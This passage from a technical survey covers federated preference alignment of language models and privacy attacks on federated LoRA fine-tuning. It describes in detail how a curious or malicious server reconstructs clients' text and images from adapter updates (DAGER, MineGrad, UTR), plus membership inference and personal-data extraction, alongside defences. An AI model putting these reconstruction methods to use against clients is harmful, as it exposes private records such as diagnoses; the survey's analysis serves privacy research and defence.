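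‖λ₁g₁ + … + λ_M g_M‖² + γ(λ₁² + … + λ_M²).

The first term is MGDA, which finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. The second, with strength γ, makes the weights more equal. The client steps in the combined direction and uploads a single adapter at the end of the round. In the alternative, FedCMOO, clients send the server a gradient for every objective, and the server picks one set of weights for all clients.

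The penalty is there because clients sample different prompts and answers, and small differences in the gradients can change MGDA's weights abruptly. If two objectives' gradients point the same way and have lengths 1 and 1.01, MGDA puts all the weight on the first. If noise reverses the lengths at another client, that client puts all the weight on the second. With γ = 0.05, the weights become about 0.6 and 0.4 at one client and 0.4 and 0.6 at the other. Nourzad and colleagues call this mismatch between clients multi-objective disagreement drift, and prove that the penalty and larger batches limit it. It can arise even when all clients have the same data and goals. Both clients in the example would still move in the same direction, so unstable weights are harmful only when the objectives' gradients also point in different directions.

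The main experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, rank-16 adapters, eight clients and 16 rounds. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, which two public reward models scored from 0 to 1. FIRM scored higher than FedCMOO on helpfulness and similarly on harmlessness. A second experiment added conciseness, which conflicts with helpfulness because the helpfulness model tends to give higher scores to long answers.

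| Objective | Before training | FIRM | FedCMOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Harmlessness | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Conciseness | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Harmlessness changed little under either method. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only two clients, FIRM raised helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.70 and harmlessness from 0.08 to 0.11. Removing the penalty in a two-client run made the weights fluctuate and lowered the rewards. Nourzad and colleagues did not compare FIRM with fixed equal weights, which performed as well as a more elaborate conflict-removal method on image models. That comparison matters here because the penalty pulls the weights towards equal values.

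FIRM can also favour one objective by replacing the penalty with λ₁²/p₁ + … + λ_M²/p_M, where p is a preference vector. If this penalty dominates, the weights λ become proportional to p and the method reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. A model trained with most of the weight on helpfulness first answered yes and then added cautions when asked whether it was acceptable to shoot a burglar. The balanced model advised asking a lawyer or the police.

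The whole federation shares one vector p, and Nourzad and colleagues leave personalized versions to future work. Clients supply the prompts in these experiments, but their own judgements play almost no part because the reward models define what counts as helpful or harmless. In one test, half the clients used a different helpfulness model, and the results were similar. This shows that FIRM tolerates clients measuring the same goal differently, which is easier than reconciling different goals.

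### Rewards that differ between clients

*FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lets each client define its own rewards. Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each prompt, here 16, and rewards each answer by how it compares with the others. GRPO saves memory on the client because it does not need the second network that PPO trains to estimate future rewards.

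Each client has a reward for correct answers and others for qualities such as format. During training, the client raises a reward's weight when successive gradients point in similar directions and lowers it when they oppose each other. This is meant to shift effort from formatting, which models learn quickly, to accuracy.

The client then uploads its model changes together with the names and current weights of its rewards. The server uses the names to group clients by task, such as maths or coding. Within a group, a client with a lower accuracy weight counts for more, because Wang and colleagues take a low weight to mean that the client has nearly finished learning to be accurate. The server then combines the groups into one global model, using an average weighted by data size.

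This measures accuracy only indirectly, because the weights add up to one and a client's accuracy weight may also be low because its other rewards still need improvement. The formula can also divide influence very unevenly. The server applies a softmax to the inverse weights, so clients with accuracy weights of 0.4 and 0.5 receive 62% and 38% of the influence, but clients with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 receive 99.3% and 0.7%.

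Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for three rounds. The only baseline was FedGRPO, which averages the clients' GRPO updates by data size. The maths experiments had 10 clients, and the experiments in which clients held different datasets had 15.

| Setting | Test | FedGRPO | FedMOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, different rewards | GSM8K | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| | MATH | 65.8% | 67.0% |
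| | HumanEval | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Different datasets and rewards | GSM8K | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| | MATH | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| | HumanEval | 50.6% | 52.4% |

The gains on HumanEval amount to three of its 164 problems. In the MATH run with different datasets, the new averaging rule alone raised accuracy from 62.6% to 64.0%, and adaptive reward weights added the remaining 0.8 points.

The clients' rewards were also close to compatible. All the clients rewarded correct answers, and they differed over things like the number of tags, code length and repetition. FedMOA therefore shows that a server can combine clients with different formatting rewards, but it does not test clients that disagree about the content of a good answer.

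### A starting point for each group

Yang and colleagues designed Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO) for clients with very little data. It addresses conflicts between clients and conflicts among each client's own objectives together. Each client has a preference vector and a separate DPO loss for each objective, and the client tries to reduce its largest weighted loss. For example, if a client weights helpfulness at 0.8 and safety at 0.2, and its losses are 0.5 and 0.9, the weighted losses are 0.40 and 0.18. The client therefore tries to reduce the helpfulness loss, even though its unweighted safety loss is higher.

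Training has four steps:

1. The server puts clients together if their weighted losses, measured on the untrained model, have the same order from largest to smallest. It then divides these groups further by how each client's losses would have to change to match its preferences.
2. Each group trains a shared adapter. Clients choose steps that do not worsen their worst-served objective, and may let other objectives worsen by a limited amount.
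3. The group trains this adapter further so that it adapts well. Clients take a few steps on small samples of their data, and the server moves the shared starting point towards the results.
4. A new client joins the closest group and adapts its starting point with 20 local examples.

APO trains an aligner, a model that rewrites an existing answer. The aligner's prompt lists the client's preference weights in plain text, so two clients can get different rewrites from the same adapter.

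Yang and colleagues used 131 training clients on Fed-ChatbotPA, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, and 95 on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They randomly assigned 50 examples to each client and tested on clients left out of training. The adapters had rank 8. An automatic reward model scored the answers from 0 to 1, weighted by each client's preferences. The six baselines included the untrained model, two methods that adapt to a user from a few examples, and FedAvg followed by the same local adaptation.

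| Model | Dataset | Best baseline | APO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The typical gain may be smaller than the headline figure, which appears to be a best result, because APO's average score was 0.72 and its best 0.79 in a separate test of the grouping rule with Llama on UltraFeedback. When Yang and colleagues compared APO with FedAvg at several points in training, the average lead was 1.8 points on UltraFeedback and 3.3 on Fed-ChatbotPA. The grouping rule itself contributed little, since grouping clients by their raw preference vectors instead gave an average of 0.70.

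Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that separate starting points may be unnecessary. In their tests, one shared start adapted as well as group models, provided that every group had equal influence on its training. However, they trained reward models on hundreds of comparisons per client, and a client with 20 examples may gain more from starting close to its goal. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) instead treats each user's intent as a hidden variable to infer. It identifies the same obstacle, that each client holds too little data to show fine differences between users.

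### Whose preferences count

In the example with answers X and Y, the choice of rule determines the outcome before training starts. The table gives each client's DPO loss, which starts at 0.69 for both.

| Rule | Shared model's σ(h) for X | First client's loss | Second client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by data | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Equal weights, or minimise the worse loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
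| A separate adapter for each client | None shared | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Weighting clients by the amount of data they have counts each comparison equally. Protecting the worst-off client leaves the base model unchanged here. This isn't neutral, because if the base model already favours X, both clients get X, and the model's developer has in effect made the choice for them.

FedGD samples groups equally, so each group has the same influence regardless of its size. With groups of 15 and 5, each client in the smaller group has three times the influence of a client in the larger one. Someone must also decide how many groups there are. FedMOA gives more influence to clients whose reward weights suggest they are already accurate. This makes sense for maths problems but offers no way to settle a dispute over values.

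Giving each client a separate adapter avoids settling their preferences by vote. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a compromise model defeats the purpose of stating preferences. If one submarine operator wants to save fuel and another wants the richest treasure, a compromise model could send both submarines to a middling site. Both would get acceptable scores, but neither operator would control the result. However, separate adapters also leave clients without a common standard. Jiang and colleagues list as an open problem how a federation could enforce safety limits on all clients when each has its own preference adapter.

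They also ask who controls the server, how anyone checks that contributors consented, and what a community can do if the combined model harms it. The averaging rules don't address these questions. Jiang and colleagues propose that benchmarks report each client's results, the worst-off client's results, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. Most of these studies mainly report an average reward, which can hide such gaps.

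### What a preference vector reveals

Preferences can themselves be sensitive. A clinic's weights might show that it puts speed above caution, and a person's choices between political answers can reveal their opinions. The methods differ in how much of this information the server sees.

| Method | What the server learns about preferences |
|---|---|
| FedMOA | The names and weights of each client's rewards |
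| APO | Which group each client belongs to, from measures computed with its preference vector |
| FedGD | Which trial model fits each client best |
| FedPref | Which clients' updates are similar, but not their weights |
| FIRM | Each client's adapter; the preference vector is common to all |

Even when the weights are hidden, a server that can sort clients by their preferences can learn those preferences. In Kim and colleagues' simulation with unequal groups, the grouping step recovered all four true groups exactly. They report this as a success, which it is for training, but it also means that the server could tell every client's preferences without seeing any comparisons. In a real federation, the number of groups and their meaning would be less obvious.

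None of the papers on FIRM, FedMOA, FedPref and APO tests whether a client's preferences can be recovered from what it sends, so how much leaks is unknown. Yang and colleagues state that their work raises no privacy concerns, but research outside language models gives reason for doubt. *PPA* (2022) describes an attack that infers from federated training which classes a user prefers, and reports that it works in many settings, including two commercial applications. A finished model may also expose the comparisons used to train it. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues that DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO does, which makes it easier to tell whether a particular comparison was in the training set.

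## What a client's adapter updates reveal to the server

A client computes its adapter updates from its private examples, and gradient inversion works backwards from the updates to reconstruct those examples. LoRA makes this harder because its updates are small, but they can still contain readable data. How much the server can recover depends mostly on how many examples the client combines in each update and whether the server tampers with the model it sends out.

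### How inputs get into the gradients

If a client takes one plain gradient step and uploads its new A and B, the server can subtract the starting values it sent to get the gradient multiplied by the learning rate.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token n reaches an adapted matrix as a list of numbers x_n, and the matrix turns it into y_n = (W + sBA)x_n. Let δ_n be the gradient of the client's loss with respect to y_n, which training computes by working backwards from the loss. If A changes by a small amount ΔA, then y_n changes by sB(ΔA)x_n, and the loss changes by the sum of δ_nᵀsB(ΔA)x_n over all tokens. Collecting the terms that multiply ΔA, and then doing the same for B, gives

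gradient for A = s Σ (Bᵀδ_n) x_nᵀ

gradient for B = s Σ δ_n (A x_n)ᵀ,

where Σ adds over every token in the batch.

Since Bᵀδ_n contains r numbers, the gradient for A has r rows, each a weighted sum of the client's private inputs. The gradient for B has r columns, each a weighted sum of the backward signals δ_n. The inputs affect B's gradient only indirectly, through those signals and through A x_n, which compresses each input to r numbers.

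B usually starts at zero, so the gradient for A is also zero and the client's first step reveals nothing through A. This protection ends as soon as B changes, so the server only has to wait for a later step.

Uploading only B, as clients do in FFA-LoRA, exposes their training inputs less directly than uploading A. It is still not safe, because a server can search for inputs that would have produced the same gradient.

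### Why the rank limits exact recovery

The server can try to recover text from weighted sums of inputs because text comes from a finite vocabulary. At the model's first layer, x_n depends only on the token and, in some models, its position, so the server can use the frozen weights to compute every possible x_n. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) checks whether each candidate x_n is a weighted sum of the mixtures in the gradient.

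Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, represented by the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the client's text uses the first two. At rank 2, the gradient for A might have the rows (2, 3, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Weighted sums of these rows can produce the first two vectors but not the third, so the server learns exactly which tokens the client used. At rank 1, the server might see only (2, 3, 0). No token's vector is a multiple of that row, so the test rejects all three tokens, including the two the client used.

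The same happens at realistic sizes. If a client trains on 10 tokens at rank 16, the 16 rows normally span the same 10-dimensional space as the inputs. Every true token passes the test, and a wrong one almost never does, because 10 dimensions are a tiny part of a space with thousands. With 20 tokens, the 16 rows span only part of the inputs' 20-dimensional space, and the true tokens generally fall outside that part.

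The test works only if the number of tokens is no greater than the adapter's rank. At rank 16, the limit is 16 tokens, or about a dozen English words. For the gradient of a full weight matrix, the limit is the model's width, which is 4,096 for Llama-2-7B.

A low rank does not guarantee privacy. Above the limit, the exact test fails, but the upload still contains 16 mixtures of the client's inputs. The limit also applies to each matrix separately. The query, key and value matrices in an attention layer all receive the same inputs, so adapters on all three could give the server up to 48 mixtures of the same 20 tokens.

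### A server that follows the protocol

An honest-but-curious server must infer a client's data from its updates alone. From gradients of the full attention matrices, *DAGER* recovers whole batches of up to 128 text sequences almost perfectly, with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores (overlap with the original in single words and word pairs) above 0.99. The attack also works on LoRA updates, but it is limited by the adapter's rank. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) tested it on 16-token sequences in *MineGrad* and found that recovery fell sharply when the rank was below 16.

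Images have no vocabulary to search, so the server starts from a guess at the client's image, computes the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one the client uploaded. Different images can produce nearly the same gradient, and the fewer numbers the client uploads, the more such images there are.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested whether a server could reconstruct images from LoRA gradients alone. They used vision transformers, which process image patches much as language models process tokens. The server recovered small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities) relatively well, but failed on larger ones from ImageNet. Smaller pretrained models leaked less, probably because their adapters have fewer parameters.

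One proof shows that the possible reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes that the search has a single, well-behaved minimum, which is not true when matching a neural network's gradients. It therefore supports the experiments but does not guarantee that large images are safe.

### A server that chooses the architecture

The server also decides which parameters the clients train. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, showed that this choice alone can make LoRA updates leak much more about clients' data. They started from GIAS, an existing attack that uses a generator trained on similar public images to limit its guesses to realistic ones. On LoRA updates from a small vision transformer, GIAS often returned images with their patches in the wrong places.

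A server can ask clients to train positional embeddings in every layer after the first, as well as the adapters. A positional embedding is a list of numbers that marks where a patch belongs in the image. The gradient of these embeddings contains a separate list for each position, so the server can tell which part of the image a signal came from. The adapter's low rank does not compress this extra information.

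The usual measure of image recovery is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a gain of 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error. For one CIFAR-10 image and one training step, the added embeddings raised PSNR from 15.77 to 25.91 dB. They also raised structural similarity (SSIM), on which identical images score 1, from 0.34 to 0.79. The PSNR gain was 7.83 dB on faces of 128 by 128 pixels and 11.74 dB on photographs of cars.

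The main CIFAR-10 figures come from an adapter with both factors initialized randomly. The usual initialization of B to zero offered little protection, since the gradients of B, the positional embeddings and the classifier were enough to reconstruct images with a PSNR of 23.47 dB.

The result also depends on a good generator. The face generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a selection of enhanced CelebA photographs, so it had probably learned from some of the same celebrities. The car generator was trained on a separate collection, and some of the car reconstructions were noisy.

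Larger batches removed most of the advantage. The table gives PSNR in decibels for a single training step, with the faces reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images in the batch | Faces, GIAS | Faces, with added embeddings | CIFAR-10, with added embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.48 | 22.44 | 25.91 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 17.25 | 20.97 |
| 16 | 10.80 | 12.79 | 13.71 |
| 32 | 10.63 | 11.89 | 11.83 |

Badiya and colleagues classify their server as honest-but-curious because it does not change the weights and the clients get a model that is at least as good. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on cars, so a client could not detect the attack by monitoring its accuracy. The label is debatable, since the server adds the parameters to extract data.

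### A server that tampers with the weights

A malicious server can get around the rank limit by controlling how the client's tokens are mixed in each row of the gradient. In MineGrad, the server alters both the base model and the adapter so that a different token dominates each row. It can then recover that token from the row, even when the client trained on far more tokens than the rank. At rank 4, the server recovers four tokens from one matrix and others from other layers.

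The usual zero initialization of B does not help here, because the server supplies the starting values of both factors. MineGrad swaps the two labels, so its B is the matrix that receives the input, which is A in the formulas above.

Sami, Sen and Güler tested the attack on 16-token sequences from five text datasets, with rank-4 adapters in four layers. Recovery was perfect or nearly so for BERT-base and two sizes of RoBERTa, which each scored 1.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest matching sequence of words. BERT-large scored 0.91 to 0.94. On GPT-2, the server recovered over 99% of tokens. Lowering the rank to 2 did not protect the client, because the server could use adapters in more layers.

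Longer texts and larger batches did make recovery harder. With 32-token sequences from Yahoo Answers, the share of tokens recovered fell from 100% to about 79%, although the server could improve on this by also altering the model's word embeddings. With batches of 16-token sequences, the server recovered these shares:

| Sequences in the batch | Tokens recovered, range over five datasets |
|---|---|
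| 8 | 97.8% to 99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8% to 91.1% |
| 32 | 60.2% to 66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6% to 52.2% |

From a batch, the server recovers an average of the words at each position and then looks for the vocabulary entries that best fit that average. It learns a set of words for each position but not which words belong to the same sentence. A 42% recovery rate is therefore a serious leak of names or diagnoses, but it does not mean the server can read 42% of the client's documents.

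MineGrad is not designed to keep the model useful. Sami, Sen and Güler argue that this hardly matters, because the server needs only one round, phones usually train in the background, and few clients verify a pretrained model before using it. Their argument is weaker for a hospital consortium that evaluates its model after every round.

### Results for a different kind of adapter

Some of the most alarming results concern bottleneck adapters, which people often confuse with LoRA. A bottleneck adapter is a small network placed in or between the layers of a frozen model. It compresses its input, applies an activation function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and expands the result. Its compressing layer also adds a trainable constant, or bias, to each output.

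An adapter leaks more directly if its compressing layer has a bias and is followed by an activation function. For one output of that layer, each token adds its input to the layer times its bias gradient to the weight gradient. If the activation function lets only one token through for that output, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns that token's input exactly. A LoRA adapter normally has no bias and no activation function between its factors, so this attack normally doesn't apply to it.

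In the PEFTLeak attack (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025, *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*), a malicious server sets the weights so that it can reconstruct clients' images from their adapter updates. Badiya and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and found that the PSNR of the reconstructions fell only from 16.25 dB for one image to 14.36 dB for a batch of 32, and their SSIM from 0.80 to 0.59. Badiya and colleagues' own attack was far better for single images, but its reconstructions had an SSIM of only 0.11 for a batch of 32. In a full training run, PEFTLeak recovered nothing, because the clients' own training changed the weights it depends on.

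The UTR attack needs only an honest-but-curious server. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect recovery of text from Qwen2.5-7B in batches of up to 128 sequences. Results were similar on GPT-2 Large for batches of up to 32 sequences, but at 64 the attack failed completely on two of the three datasets.

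All the experiments use bottleneck adapters, and the paper states that the attack "would not directly apply to other PEFT approaches". PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, includes LoRA. The result is easy to misread as being about LoRA because the abstract refers to "low-rank adapters" and the introduction names LoRA as an example of an adapter.

The adapters were also very wide. Chen, Luo and colleagues prove that the attack can recover at most as many tokens as the bottleneck has dimensions, and they found that narrower bottlenecks leaked less. Their main experiments set the bottleneck to half the model's width, which is 1,792 dimensions for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 16 for a typical LoRA adapter.

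The comparison with DAGER also needs care, because Chen, Luo and colleagues say they rebuilt the method from its description. They say it has no public code, but the DAGER paper links to an implementation. In their tests, this rebuilt version recovered single sequences perfectly from BERT and GPT-2 but scored zero on Qwen2.5-7B.

### What weakens recovery

The attacks have been strongest when a client computes one gradient on a few short examples. Real clients usually take many steps on many examples, and experiments have tested only some of the settings in between.

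| Attack | Adapter | Examples per upload | Local steps | Rank or bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positional embeddings | LoRA, images | 1 to 32 | 1 to 8 | 16 to 128 |
| MineGrad | LoRA, mostly text | 1 to 64 | 1 | 2 to 16 |
| UTR | Bottleneck, text | 1 to 128 | 1 | An eighth to all of the model's width |

In every study, combining more examples in an upload made them harder to recover. The two LoRA attacks performed much worse with 32 examples than with one, and neither was tested on the hundreds or thousands that a hospital might use in a round.

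Several local steps also reduce recovery, but their effect is hard to separate from that of more examples. Badiya and colleagues gave each client 16 images and two to eight local steps. PSNR with the added embeddings was 13.1 to 13.6 dB, close to the 13.71 dB for 16 images in a single step, so most of the protection seems to come from the number of images.

Guo, Wang and colleagues found that gradient matching reconstructed images poorly from locally trained updates, even when the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The reconstructions had a PSNR of 11.5 to 15.2 dB, or 10.5 to 11.6 dB when the server treated the whole update as one gradient. The tests used full gradients from ResNet-18, an image model without LoRA, so they are only indirect evidence about adapters.

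The AdamW optimiser rescales each number in the gradient separately, so the rows of the update are no longer exact weighted sums of the inputs, which should disturb DAGER's test. This rescaling would not necessarily stop a malicious server. MineGrad recovered every token of 16-token sequences after one step with Adam, a closely related optimiser, because each row was still recognisably close to a single token.

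Lowering the rank was the least reliable protection. It makes the exact test for text fail, but at rank 16 the added embeddings still raised PSNR by 10.67 dB over GIAS, about the same gain as at rank 128. MineGrad compensated for a low rank by using more layers.

### Defences tried against these attacks

Most of the papers tested simple changes to the gradients, such as adding random noise, capping their size (clipping) or setting the smallest entries to zero (pruning).

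| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | Added positional embeddings | SSIM fell from 0.79 to 0.31 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | Added positional embeddings | SSIM fell to 0.03 |
| Noise, standard deviation up to 1 | MineGrad | Recovery stayed high |
| Clipping the gradient's length to 4 | Added positional embeddings | SSIM 0.77, almost unchanged |
| Clipping gradients to 1 | MineGrad | The attack failed |
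| Pruning 99% of entries | MineGrad | No effect |
| Pruning 99% of entries | UTR | About 25% of the text recovered |
| Dropout in the attention layers, 10% and 40% | MineGrad | 92% to 95% and 58% to 63% of tokens recovered |

The noise levels are not comparable, because noise hides a gradient only if the noise is large relative to that gradient. A malicious server can choose weights that make the gradients large, which probably explains why MineGrad still worked under noise that would have defeated the image attack. A fixed amount of noise therefore guarantees little privacy unless the client first caps the gradient's size, as in differential privacy, which scales the noise to the cap.

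Clipping alone is a less convincing defense than the MineGrad result suggests. Clipping a gradient's length shrinks it without changing its direction, and the image attack compares only directions. Sami, Sen and Güler do not say whether they clipped the gradient's length or each number in it. If they clipped the length, a server that allowed for the unknown scale might still recover the tokens.

Pruning failed against MineGrad because MineGrad's altered model concentrates the data in a few large entries, which pruning keeps. Pruning reduced UTR's recovery to under 5% only when clients discarded 99.9% of the entries.

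Noise did stop UTR, but Chen, Luo and colleagues report that the amount needed made the model unusable. The noise multiplier (the noise relative to the clipping limit) that cut recovery below 2% is 1.0 in their text but 2.0 in their table. Their server also adds the noise after combining the clients' gradients, which would not protect clients from an honest-but-curious server, because it sees each gradient before the noise is added.

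Guo, Wang and colleagues recommend avoiding sigmoid activation functions, using more complex networks, training with larger batches and several local steps, and checking the model for tampering before training. Their advice on network design comes mainly from image models trained without LoRA, and it is in tension with their own finding that smaller models leak less under LoRA.

Checking the model is the most useful of the three against a malicious server. If the base model is public, clients can compare the server's copy with one downloaded from the developer, which would expose the altered base model that MineGrad relies on. Clients can also refuse to train parameters beyond the agreed adapter, which would block the added positional embeddings. The shared adapter is harder to check, because a client can't tell whether it is the honest average without seeing the other clients' uploads.

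These checks cannot detect an honest-but-curious server, because it changes nothing that a client could inspect. Even if such a server cannot reconstruct a record, it may be able to tell whether a record it already has was in the training data.

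## What the finished model reveals

Private data can leak even if nobody sees an individual update, because every client receives the combined adapter and users may later query the finished model.

Memorisation means that a model can reproduce parts of its training data. A strict test prompts the model with the beginning of a training text and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the real one exactly. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) uses 50-token continuations and counts near-copies separately.

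Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, but a positive result can still do harm. If several clinics trained a model only on notes from HIV patients, confirming that someone's note was among them reveals the diagnosis. In a federation, the test shows only that some client held the record, but if there are just two clients, one that did not hold it can infer that the other did.

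### Comparing the tuned model with the base model

The simplest membership test uses the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so a low loss suggests membership, but predictable text can have a low loss without having been used in training. For example, a routine nursing note might have a loss of 1.0 under the base model and 0.9 after fine-tuning, while an unusual case history goes from 3.0 to 2.2. A test based only on the tuned model's loss would pick the routine note, even though the larger drop for the case history suggests that it is the more likely member.

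Any client in a LoRA federation can compare the loss on a note with and without the adapter, because it holds both the base model and the shared adapter. A lower loss with the adapter is only a clue that someone trained on the note, since fine-tuning also lowers the loss on similar notes that nobody trained on.

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) assembled fifteen membership attacks, including five existing attacks that they improved by using the base model as a reference. They fine-tuned three models on each of three tasks: sorting news articles, chatting, and answering medical exam questions. A single party trained the models on 8,000 to 10,000 examples, with rank-4 adapters and three passes through the data (epochs). The researchers call these settings conservative because the models had not yet badly overfitted.

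Each attack's score is its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best AUC first without the base model as a reference, then with it.

| Model | News | Chat | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.581, 0.603 | 0.540, 0.546 | 0.569, 0.592 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.682, 0.721 | 0.599, 0.643 | 0.633, 0.686 |
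| Llama-2 7B | 0.735, 0.765 | 0.687, 0.721 | 0.689, 0.775 |

The base model helped in all nine cases, though often only slightly. Ran and colleagues highlight 0.775, the highest of the nine figures, but the attacks on GPT-2 XL did little better than guessing. Each entry is also the best result from several attacks on the same test records, and a real attacker would not know in advance which attack to use.

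Longer training made the attacks much stronger. After ten epochs the best AUC came close to 1, especially for Llama-2. Two simple changes weakened them. Raising dropout (randomly switching off part of the network during training) from 5% to 95% cut the best AUC on Llama-2 to between 0.61 and 0.69, with almost no loss of quality on unseen text. Leaving adapters off two of the three matrices in each feed-forward layer cut it to between 0.62 and 0.65, but made the model moderately worse at the medical questions.

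### What an AUC of 0.775 means

An AUC of 0.775 means that the attack scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data 77.5% of the time. This is a poor guide to how far an attacker can trust any single guess that a record was used in training, because very different attacks can have the same AUC.

Suppose one attack scores 55% of the training records above every outside record and cannot tell the rest apart from outside records. Its AUC is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.775. Another attack that scores 55% of the outside records below every training record, and cannot tell the other outside records from training records, has the same AUC.

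If both attackers test 10,000 patients, 100 of whom were in the training data, the one that recognises training records can identify 55 of them without error. At a 1% false-positive rate, the one that recognises only outsiders correctly identifies about two and wrongly flags 99 other patients. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate distinguishes these attacks, but AUC does not.

Ran and colleagues report only AUC. If the scores of training and outside records followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.775 would correspond to finding about 10% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate, but Ran and colleagues do not show that the scores are distributed this way. The test used 512 outside records, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to about five false positives, and the test could not have measured performance at much lower false-positive rates.

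### Extracting other clients' personal data

Extraction attacks make the model produce private details that the attacker does not already have. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five clients that fine-tuned a shared model on Chinese legal documents for ten rounds, using rank-16 adapters and federated averaging. One client followed the protocol, then prompted the finished model with phrases that came just before a personal detail, such as a name, address or date of birth, in its own documents.

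The attacker tried to extract 8,870 details that appeared in one other client's documents but not in its own. A detail counted as extracted if any of the model's answers began with it. With about 71,000 prompts and 15 answers to each, the attacker recovered between 19.7% and 30.7% of the details, depending on which of five models the clients had tuned. The headline figure of 56.6% required three million prompts, and only about one answer in 9,000 yielded a new detail. For that figure, the attacker had also tuned its own copy of the model to complete such phrases, which added less than half a percentage point.

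These percentages overstate what the model learned from the other client, because a million guesses will include many real names and birthdays even if the model never trained on that client's data. The test also did not require the model to attach a detail to the right person, and the attacker cannot tell which of the plausible guesses are real.

The comparison with the untuned base models, using the smaller set of prompts, shows how much this matters.

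| Details recovered | Qwen1-8B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| By the base model | 2,319 | 2,566 |
| By the fine-tuned model | 2,483 | 2,568 |
| Only by the fine-tuned model | 682 | 407 |
| Only by the base model | 518 | 405 |

Hu and colleagues treat the details that only the fine-tuned model produced as evidence of memorisation. These make up 7.7% of the target for Qwen1 and 4.6% for Baichuan2. But the answers are random samples, so two runs of the same model would each find some details that the other missed. For Baichuan2, the number of details found only by the fine-tuned model almost equals the number found only by the base model, so there is no sign of a net leak. Qwen1 gained 164 details, but that gain is doubtful because the main results give 2,034 for the fine-tuned model, fewer than the base model found.

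Two further checks by Hu and colleagues do not rule out lucky guesses. When they replaced the labelled personal details with asterisks and trained again, the attack still recovered 2,017 details, compared with 2,034 before. They attribute this to missed labels and to legal documents that the base model had already seen, but lucky guesses would produce the same result. They also tested OLMo2-7B and Llama-2-7B, which they chose because their pretraining did not include Chinese legal documents. After one round of fine-tuning, the attack recovered 23.0% and 26.4%. Without scores for the untuned versions, these figures could also be the result of guessing.

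A more direct test prompted the models with the beginnings of the clients' training texts. The federated models' continuations were closer to the real text than the base model's, but not as close as those of a model trained on the pooled data. Some of this similarity may come from learning the style of legal documents, but the result is better evidence of memorisation than the 56.6%.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

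An adapter has far fewer trainable parameters than the full model, so it should have less room to store training text. Most comparisons support this, but only one of those described here used federated training.

Bossy and colleagues gave three simulated clients a different medical question-answering dataset each. They mixed in real hospital records, repeating 30% of them ten times, and ran five rounds with one local epoch each. They then prompted the shared model with the beginnings of records. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on medical benchmarks. The reduction was much larger for Llama 2 7B than for Mistral 7B. Federated training generally led to less memorisation than pooled training, although Llama 2 7B was a slight exception.

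Studies of ordinary training report conflicting results. Ma, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin (2024), in *Efficient and Private*, ran membership attacks on small film-review classifiers. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, ran a plagiarism detector on text that fine-tuned GPT-2 models had generated freely. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, planted a sentence containing a secret code in the training data of GPT-2 models and also ran a membership attack.

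| Study | LoRA rank | Epochs | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 8 | 3 | AUC 0.59 | AUC 0.52 |
| Wang and Li | 16 | 10 | Over 50% paraphrased copying when each text appeared 20 times | Almost no copying |
| Du and colleagues | 8 | Up to 10 | Code fully memorised; AUC 0.978 | Code fully memorised; AUC above 0.8 |

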